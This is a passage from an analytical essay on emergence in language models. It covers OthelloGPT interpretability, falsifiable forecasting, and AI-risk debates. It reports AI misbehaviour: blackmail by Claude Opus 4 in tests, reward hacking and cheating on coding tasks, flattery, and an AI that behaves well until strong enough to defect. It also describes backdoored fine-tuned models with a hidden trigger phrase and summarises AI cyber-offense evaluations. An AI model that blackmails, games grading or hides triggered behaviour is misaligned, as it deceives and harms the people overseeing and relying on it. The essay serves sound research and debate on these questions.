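Elsewhere Krakauer and colleagues accept "one or more" of these, so the list alone excludes little. Their requirement for coarse-grained variables excludes much more. For example, a network's test loss sometimes falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, which researchers call double descent. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergence, because it also happens in simple linear regression. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical pattern of a network's weights changed in kind at the peak of the curve.

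Other scientists, such as McKenzie in *Emergence* (2025), keep the broader definition, under which every ability of a language model is emergent. No experiment can decide between definitions, but the one Krakauer and colleagues propose at least excludes some abilities.

### Order from simple parts and order from data

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. For example, when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under pressure, they form quartz, which generates a voltage when squeezed. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes its order from a complex environment, as organisms do through evolution and language models through training.

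This raises the standard of evidence for language models. Training adjusts every weight individually, so a network might match each regularity in its data separately without forming a compact summary. It could still score as well as a network that had formed one.

Krakauer and colleagues add that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This cannot mean that training always rules out emergence, because they count the flocking of birds as emergent, although evolution produced the birds' tendency to keep together and match direction. If it did mean that, a sceptic could dismiss any mechanism that researchers found, because training produces everything a language model can do.

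### Three questions to ask about a network

Berti and colleagues turn the proposal into three questions:

1. Does a low-dimensional mechanism, meaning one with few variables, track the ability?
2. Does intervening on that mechanism change the behaviour?
3. Does the mechanism screen off the weights?

They note that researchers have not yet asked these questions about most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

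"Screening off" has an exact meaning in probability theory. Let B be the coarse-grained variables, X any further detail of the network's internal state, and Y the output. Then B screens off X if

P(Y | B, X) = P(Y | B).

Someone who knows B learns nothing more about the output by inspecting individual neurons.

As it stands, this condition is both too easy and too hard to meet. Every network computes its output from the numbers in its last layer, so those numbers screen off everything before them, even in a network that has learned nothing. But a useful summary is nearly always approximate, so the two sides are rarely exactly equal. A fair test therefore needs a limit on the number of variables and a permitted error, both set before anyone looks at the results.

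### The board inside OthelloGPT

The best-studied case is OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Each training game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no board, colours or rules.

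The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained one. To check whether the trained network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Their best probe was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time.

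This comparison is essential because probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They ran 2,000 of these tests, half of them on positions that no legal game could reach. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with about 2.6 if the edits had made no difference.

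Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, had misclassified at least 20% of squares when used to tell black discs from white. The error fell to 0.4% when Nanda and colleagues used probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. They could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board by adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

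Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence that the network uses this board "weak". That seems too harsh, because these experiments answer the questions about tracking and intervention fairly clearly.

The evidence for screening off is less clear. OthelloGPT almost always predicts legal moves, so the true position would predict its output well even if the network contained nothing like a board. The edits are more informative because they make the internal board differ from the position produced by the actual moves, and the output mostly matched the internal board.

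But Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses a simpler method late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in the endgame, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use more than one method.

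The network's rare mistakes could provide a further test. If it predicts an illegal move in some position, researchers could look for other games that reach the same position with the same player to move. If the mistake depends on the order of the earlier moves, the rest of the network's state affects its predictions even when the board is held fixed.

### One theory or many rules of thumb

Critics of the world-model interpretation describe OthelloGPT as a "bag of heuristics". Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount an example from earlier research. One neuron follows the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is only approximate because it ignores who owned those discs before the move.

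Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. Each tree was a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the position and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

They then replaced the neurons that the trees described well with those trees. The network's accuracy stayed high, whereas removing the same neurons caused a sharp drop. This is close to a direct test of screening off, because a neuron's own weights no longer matter if a short rule can do its job. The test is still partial, because they left the other neurons in place.

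Another experiment by Singh and colleagues showed how much the rules leave out. They switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons clearly matter for that pattern, but in most cases something else kept the move's probability up, and the researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

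The objection about heuristics concerns how OthelloGPT works out the board and the legal moves, and whether that method is compact enough to count as a theory of the game. It does not show that the network lacks a board. Whether the method is compact depends on whether one counts individual cases or the rule that generates them. A full list of the lines of discs that can make a move legal has 960 entries for the 60 playable squares, but the rule that generates the list fits in one sentence. Any program that checks all the squares at once will look like many small local checks.

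The dispute becomes testable if both sides agree to measure the length of the shortest program that reproduces the network's rules. Carroll and Parola use this measure to separate compressible from incompressible cases. The program will be short if the rules for different squares are shifted copies of one another, and long if each square has its own exceptions.

None of these results depended on model size. Singh and colleagues cite work that found a board representation in a network with a single layer, although it was stronger in deeper networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar board features. An optimist therefore cannot use the board representation as evidence that larger models will acquire new abilities. However, it is evidence against a sceptic's claim that predicting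 sequences can never produce a model of what generated them.

### A circuit in a language model

Researchers have also traced mechanisms in commercial language models. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to want to do harm. They wrote 129 two-option questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When a sentence suggesting harmful intent came before each question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

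Goel and colleagues traced the fall to attention, the process by which a network passes information between tokens. Internal features associated with harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

A low-dimensional mechanism tracks the behaviour here, and changing it has a large effect. But the experiment does not establish screening off, because nine of the 129 answers were still wrong, and the feature explains why the model fails to give the right answers but not how it knows them.

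Unlike fine-tuning, adjusting one feature cannot add the answers to 129 different questions, so the model must already have had them. The result is therefore more relevant to elicitation than to emergence. An optimist who suspects a hidden ability elsewhere could predict that a similarly small intervention will reveal it.

Berti and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025) for a mechanism behind an ability itself, a three-stage circuit that performs symbol abstraction, then induction, then retrieval. Such evidence bears directly on whether networks can learn to manipulate symbols, a question that benchmark scores do not settle.

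### Whether a network can fail the test

Experiments can refute a claim about a particular mechanism. If editing OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board had not changed its moves, that would have been evidence against the claim that it uses that representation. The more general claim that *some* coarse-grained mechanism explains an ability is harder to refute, because researchers may have missed the mechanism.

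Probes can easily miss structure that is present in a network, as happened with OthelloGPT. When linear probes failed with the labels "black" and "white", Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. It did have one, but finding it required different labels.

The tools for studying networks also keep changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the version published earlier that year. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that because a network packs many features into limited space, features that never interact in practice can still have strong connections. A researcher who reads the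 weights directly may see a mechanism where there is none, or miss a real one among the spurious connections.

Krakauer and colleagues do not always allow for this. They cite Anthropic researchers' finding that the model's mechanisms could apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and treat it as a sign of needless complexity. The model may be that complicated, or researchers may not yet have found the right variables.

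Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proven difficult. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and it now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

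These decisions are weak evidence that compact mechanisms do not exist. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Some researchers are more hopeful about interpreting networks. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a finding by the company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

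A convincing negative result would need a tool with a known success rate. Researchers could measure this rate by running the tool on networks built with a known mechanism and on networks built without it. Suppose the tool detects 90% of the mechanisms and wrongly reports a mechanism in 20% of the networks without one. If someone thinks a new network has a 50% chance of containing such a mechanism, a failed search should lower that estimate to about 11%. If the tool detects only 30% of the mechanisms, a failed search should lower it only to about 47%.

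A sceptic could also make the negative claim refutable by stating, for example, that no set of 50 or fewer variables, read by a linear probe, will both predict and control 90% of a given model's answers on test T. Finding such a set would refute the claim. An optimist can make the opposite claim refutable by naming the variables before the experiment.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, and expect many of these to exceed human ones. They deny that anyone has shown emergent *intelligence*, which they define as the internal use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems. People do this largely through analogy, as when physicists apply the inverse-square law to gravity, light and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot relate them to each other or adapt them to something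 new, so by this definition it is capable but not intelligent.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability from intelligence by definition, so no test score or mathematical proof could refute the distinction. But they also say there is "little reason" to expect intelligence from systems trained only for capability. This is a claim about what training produces, and OthelloGPT is evidence against it. Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict moves, but it formed a coarse-grained internal representation of the board.

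They describe human intelligence as economical, or "less is more", because it solves problems quickly and with little energy. Economy is measurable, but the result depends on which resource is counted. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, yet a run cost thousands of dollars. Until someone specifies the resource and the amount allowed, a defender of the claim can switch to whichever measure the model does worst on.

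Analogy is easier to test with the methods used on OthelloGPT. Researchers could look for the variable that a model uses to work out how gravity weakens with distance, then change it so that the model's answers follow an inverse-cube law. If the model's answers about light and sound change in the same way, it is using one concept for all three. If only the answers about gravity change, that would be evidence that it uses separate methods.

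Krakauer and colleagues base their account of learning from instruction on an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both groups developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that let them infer which set applied. People could also form this pattern within minutes when someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated the equivalent in a language model.

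One successful demonstration would overturn that claim. Language models routinely follow new instructions, but the comparison also requires internal evidence. Researchers could teach a model the same associations in two ways, once through many examples with feedback and once through a one-sentence explanation, and check whether both produce the same internal pattern and the same inferences. The human experiment, as Krakauer and colleagues describe it, also measured patterns of activity. A critic who objected that an instruction changes only the model's activations, but not its weights, would therefore be demanding more of the model than the experiment showed in people.

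## Emergence in arguments about AI risk

Most people who worry about emergent abilities care more about what a larger network might do than about how a network is organised inside. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned that developers were racing to build bigger and bigger "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, based its case for new rules partly on the claim that "dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly". By then, others were already using research on emergence to argue that there was less to worry about.

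### Testable and untestable warnings

The warning that a larger model might unexpectedly gain a dangerous ability has the same form as the claim that some new ability will appear at some scale, so no one can refute it by showing that a particular model is harmless. The warning may still be true, but test results are no help in judging how seriously to take it.

The claim that a dangerous ability will emerge becomes testable when someone describes the ability. OpenAI did this with its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. "Many" and "hardened" are vague enough for testers to disagree about a borderline model, but a model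 that cannot break into any hardened system clearly falls short.

A warning that something "might" happen can also be tested if it includes a probability. Suppose someone thinks that each new leading model has an independent 20% chance of crossing a stated threshold. One model that doesn't cross it is only weak evidence against this estimate. Ten in a row would be stronger evidence, because the chance of that is only about 11% if the estimate is right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

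### Precautions without a forecast

People buy fire extinguishers without predicting a fire. In the simplest account of such decisions, a precaution is worth taking if

p · r · H > C,

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its cost, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $10 million and would halve the risk of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The testing is worthwhile if p is above 0.2%. A developer who cannot tell whether p is 1% or 10% should still do the tests, since both figures are well above 0.2%.

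So the signatories of the pause letter did not need to predict which ability would appear, but they needed a reason to think that p was high enough. "Nobody can rule it out" is not such a reason, because it is also true of events with a probability of one in a billion. A better reason is that people who test models have often been surprised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a set of hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

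Even a tiny probability of everyone dying seems to justify almost any precaution, but this reasoning applies to not building superintelligence as well as to building it. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the blogger SE Gyges quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, since people already die of age and disease. Someone who wants a pause therefore has to argue that the risk from building is larger than the harm from waiting, which requires estimates of both.

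A precaution also needs a condition for ending it. The pause letter called for safety rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not specify a test for this. If supporters fear an ability that nobody has thought of, no list of passed tests can remove that fear, and the pause would never end. They can avoid this by stating which results would allow training to resume.

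### From "mirage" to safety

The reassuring argument began when Schaeffer and colleagues found that the choice of metric can create a jump. In its May 2023 article about their work, Stanford HAI quoted the pause letter and reported Schaeffer's view that we can "perhaps" consider that particular concern settled. Schaeffer accepted that artificial general intelligence might have huge consequences, but said that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

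The finding does weaken one argument for alarm, that abilities have repeatedly come from nowhere. It does not follow that they are safe, because harm often depends on complete success. A thief who opens three of a vault's four locks leaves with nothing. If an attack on a company takes 32 steps, and the attacker has the same chance of getting each one right, the chance of success is:

| Chance of getting each step right | All 32 steps in one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
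|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 72% | over 99.9% |

An improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 looks modest on a continuous metric, but it turns a patient attacker from a minor nuisance into one who is almost certain to get in. The table shows only how the two measures can diverge, because real steps are not equally hard and a defender who notices the first attempt may block the others. The all-or-nothing score is closer to what matters for a company that wants to keep its data. Partial credit is better suited to harms that come in degrees, since an intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen some passwords.

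Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing tests for known abilities. People get early warning of a dangerous ability only if someone has built a test for it, scored weaker models in a way that shows partial progress, and acted on the result.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published a good example for checking this. AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier networks of this kind contained a planted way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy did not.

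The network has separate sections for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists its protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on the company's Windows systems. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research section.

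Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools.

The result has several limits. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching it for intruders. AISI had switched off one of Windows's own defences because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip a stage of the attack that the designers had intended.

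These limits make the test a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed against a real company with a security team. They matter less for comparing models. If Sol faced the same network with the same faulty router, the fault cannot explain why Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

### Whether partial scores gave warning

The announced result for Sol on Zero Energy is simply that it failed. Its predecessors' scores on The Last Ones, an easier AISI network, are more informative. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that an attack on that network has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones so that testers can score progress continuously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

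Someone could have used Opus's partial score to forecast how often attempts would succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 22%, and an average of 22 would imply about 46%. The true figures were 0 and 3 out of 10, so some steps must be harder than others. The forecast would have predicted success too early, but the partial scores were still clear evidence that a complete attack on this network was close.

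They gave less warning about hardened networks. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had found in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Sol had "clear limitations against hardened targets". Yet Sol was not starting from nothing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

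| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A forecaster who saw Sol's column could reasonably have expected a better model to break into some hardened systems. It would have been hard to predict that the next model would succeed in every completed run on Zero Energy, particularly because the difficulty labels are unreliable. Sol did slightly better on the challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy.

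The result surprised the people best placed to forecast it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI had anticipated the possibility, but only once the model existed. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level.

Schaeffer's claim is therefore partly right here, but no one can properly test "see it coming" until he specifies how far ahead. He could say that continuous scores will let someone publish, at least six months in advance, the date when a model will first break into a given kind of network, accurate to within three months. That claim would be risky given the record so far on hardened networks.

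A failure also depends on how much computation the testers allow. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that their progress kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the computation they used, with no plateau. A failed test therefore supports the conclusion "This model cannot break into the network" only up to the budget tested. The conclusion may also stop holding when the model is updated under the same product name. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version.

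All-or-nothing scores can also hide progress that would matter to an attacker once models reach the maximum score. Both Astra models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but the median successful attempt took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168.

AISI's work also illustrates a different use of "emerge". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy, and that developers do not explicitly train for it. The Zero Energy scores do not test this causal claim. A developer could test it by training two otherwise similar models, one with hacking material and one without, and comparing them.

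### Goals that nobody trained for

The Stanford HAI article also mentioned the fear that a larger model might turn out to be "malevolent". Curves of arithmetic scores provide no evidence about what a model will try to do, whatever the metric, because they measure only its abilities.

Yudkowsky, who has criticized the word "emergence" since 2007, makes the best-known case for this fear with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training gives an AI goals that its developers neither chose nor foresaw, much as evolution selected people for spreading their genes but also gave them a taste for ice cream. They conclude that an AI more powerful than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

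Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that a theory about deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, and none about earlier systems. Later in the essay they omit this condition and call Yudkowsky and Soares's work "fundamentally untestable". The charge deserves an answer on its merits, although the founders have a commercial interest in the question, which they partly acknowledge by opening with their critics' claim that their work will destroy the world.

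Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. The online appendix to their book says that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since they might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone.

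If training makes a model claim to be friendly whatever its goals are, the claim is equally likely whether or not it is true, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it isn't evidence of friendliness. The cookie example works because we already know that very few colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has comparable knowledge about powerful AIs. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also treat bad behaviour as evidence for their theory. Good behaviour must then be at least slight evidence against it, because the current probability is an average of the possible later ones. Millions of friendly conversations are only weak evidence against the theory if they all come from a few models with similar training.

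### Alien drives and human drives

The bad behaviour in the appendix includes blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flattery by ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that an "alien drives" theory predicts just this behaviour, in contrast to the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok named itself after a person.

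Both sides may be right, because they are comparing the theory with different alternatives. The examples are evidence against the view that developers can easily make models nice, but they do little to show whether models' drives are alien or human. A forum user who signs as S.K. objects that almost no ordinary person would turn into MechaHitler because of one badly written instruction, and cites GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a stranger example. S.K. also notes that human drives would be little comfort, since people have committed genocide.

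This dispute can't be settled without narrower definitions of "alien" and "human". People have done almost everything a chatbot might do, so someone who thinks a chatbot's drives are human can always find a precedent, and someone who thinks they are alien can always find something odd in the details. The two sides could agree on a list of behaviours in advance and have people who don't know the theories sort them into "alien" and "human".

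Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They say it would "most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory made a prediction that failed, and the complaint should be that it is false. Both complaints can hold only if the theory's defenders changed it after the failure or kept it vague enough to fit anything, and Barnett and colleagues suspect they did one or the other.

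S.K. answers that no current model could survive without people or take over, so even one with terrible goals would have nothing to gain by plotting now. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already described an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well, so this does not look like an excuse invented after the fact. But the answer makes good behaviour by weak models compatible with the theory, which leaves less evidence that could count against it.

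### Three replies to the charge

Defenders of the theory say that it has made risky predictions, but in disputes with other opponents. People who shared Yudkowsky's worries predicted general-purpose AI that acts on its own, when many experts thought it was centuries away or would remain a passive tool. Those predictions have done well, but they don't test the disputed part of the theory, because someone who expected capable AI agents to be harmless would have made the same predictions.

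A related reply is that the charge of untestability applies equally to people who say all will be well and people who say all will die. If two views predict the same observations until a superintelligence exists, no observation before then can refute either one. That logic is correct, but the two sides need not be equally confident. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves almost no room for doubt, and evidence that fits both views cannot justify that certainty, so it has to rest on the arguments alone.

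Barnett and colleagues' view is easier to test than a bare claim that "all will be well". They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as a government cannot simply switch off Microsoft, although Microsoft cannot conquer the world. They think people will notice problems at that stage and fix them in the next version. If a serious problem persisted through successive versions despite real efforts to fix it, that would be evidence against their view.

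Gyges complains that the theory of doom has no stated criteria for refutation and names two developments that should have weakened it. The first is that language models grasp human values fairly easily. The second is that training them takes so much electricity that no "brain in a box in a basement", in Yudkowsky's phrase, could outgrow human society unnoticed. The point about electricity is strong against anyone who relied on the basement scenario. The point about values is weaker, because a system can know what people value without sharing those values. Gyges also says what would change his own view, as he asks others to do. Much more energy-efficient algorithms would make him more worried.

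The remaining reply is that some true claims cannot be checked safely in advance. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a sound chain of reasoning is still a reason to worry. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same answer in their book, published two months before the essay. They write that an AI is at first too weak to kill us and later strong enough to succeed, so ideas about controlling it "can only be tested before the gap" but have to work after it, on the first try.

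Barnett and colleagues object that technologies usually develop gradually, so there is no reason to expect a sharp gap. But as in the argument about metrics, an AI's abilities could improve smoothly and still cross, at some point, from losing a conflict with humanity to winning it. Gradual progress doesn't remove that threshold, but it does give researchers weaker systems to learn from before AI reaches it. The main disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Researchers can study this now by checking whether a safety method developed on one model still works, unchanged, on a much more capable successor. Success would not prove that the method will still work once AI crosses the threshold, as Yudkowsky and Soares would point out, but repeated failure would be evidence against Barnett and colleagues' position.

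### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have already tested one premise of the argument, that training can give a model tendencies its developers did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that has a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. None of the examples expressed an opinion.

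The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Researchers who select their own questions may pick the most striking ones, so the team also used a larger set that they had fixed in advance. Misaligned answers were less common on that set but still appeared.

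Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal. A model trained on the same flawed code also stayed normal when the requests in its training data said the user needed the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change in behavior. The model seems to have picked up what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

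"Emergent" here means that nobody trained for the result, not that it depends on model size. The claim could have failed because it specifies what the researchers did, what they measured and which models they compared. If the model trained for a security class had answered just as badly, the explanation based on intentions would have been wrong.

Follow-up work made the effect easier to produce and to undo. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports instead of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it does not require a large model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found internal features in affected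 models that corresponded to a villainous character, and could turn the behaviour up or down by adjusting them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

These results give some support to each side in the dispute over goals. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate a list of possible outcomes, and those researchers found the real ones very surprising. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers cannot easily predict what training will produce. But the models behaved like a familiar kind of human villain, and a little retraining mostly fixed them, which is what Barnett and colleagues would expect. Neither side had published a prediction of this experiment, so it should not change the odds between them much.

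Betley's team also trained a version to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was there and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong. This is a real example of the kind of hidden tendency that untestable warnings invoke, but the researchers could say exactly what would reveal it.

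### How cheating could spread between agents

The complexity-science sense of emergence could also support a testable warning that groups of AI agents may behave in ways their members would not when working alone. For example, agents might reward hack, which means exploiting the grading to get credit for a task without doing what the task was for. If this habit spread only when agents could see one another's work, tests of single agents would miss it.

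Steady individual tendencies could produce a sudden change in a group. Suppose, for example, that each cheating agent converts 40% of the honest agents that see it cheat. If two honest agents see each cheater, each cheater produces 0.8 new cheaters on average, and cheating tends to die out. If three see it, each cheater produces 1.2, and cheating tends to spread, even though the agents themselves haven't changed. An experimenter could measure the conversion rate in pairs of agents, predict the number of connections at which cheating starts to spread, and test that prediction in larger networks. If cheating kept dying out well above that number, the prediction would be wrong.

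## What evidence would count against each position

The prediction about cheating agents can be proved wrong because whoever makes it has to say in advance how many connections cheating needs to spread. People can make claims about scale, missing ingredients and danger testable in the same way.

Some sceptics think current methods cannot produce continual learning. An optimist might say, "With enough scale, models will learn on the job." A sceptic might answer, "Language models will never really learn on the job, because their weights stop changing when training ends." As worded, both claims are too vague to rule out any result.

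Proponents of the competing positions could agree on a test in which a model keeps the books of 50 small companies for a month. Each company has its own rules, which the model has to learn from corrections.

| Part of the claim | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Learning a company's bookkeeping rules from a month of corrections | The same |
| Metric | Number of companies where the model makes no more errors in the fourth week than a newly hired bookkeeper would with the same records | The same |
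| Threshold | At least 40 of the 50 | Fewer than 40 |
| Bound | By the end of 2028, with at most 10²⁸ training operations | By the end of 2028, with any amount of compute |
| Elicitation | The model may save notes, but engineers may not adapt it to particular companies | The same |
| Architecture | A network of a kind already in use, with weights that stay fixed during the month | The same |
| What the claimant gives up if wrong | That this much compute is enough for learning on the job | That learning on the job requires changing the weights |

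The exact numbers matter less than both people accepting them before the test. Only the sceptic is wrong if a model within the compute limit passes, but both are wrong if the only model to pass needed 10²⁹ operations. The line on elicitation also requires the sceptic to decide beforehand whether saved notes are an acceptable way to learn.

Real predictions often lack only one or two of the details needed to test them. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* includes one by Patel, who gave 2028 as his median date for an AI that does his company's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts. He named an ability, a standard and a date, but didn't say who would judge the result or how many mistakes would be acceptable.

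People most often leave out the last line of the table. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named certain events as the time to panic, namely AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving one of the Millennium problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. He thinks both have now happened, and complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond by naming a new event that would change their minds.

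Naming a new event is reasonable if the old one has already made the person less confident. If they change only the event, they are evading the evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows the better habit. A forecaster gave up a prediction about the end of 2026 after about two months, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours.

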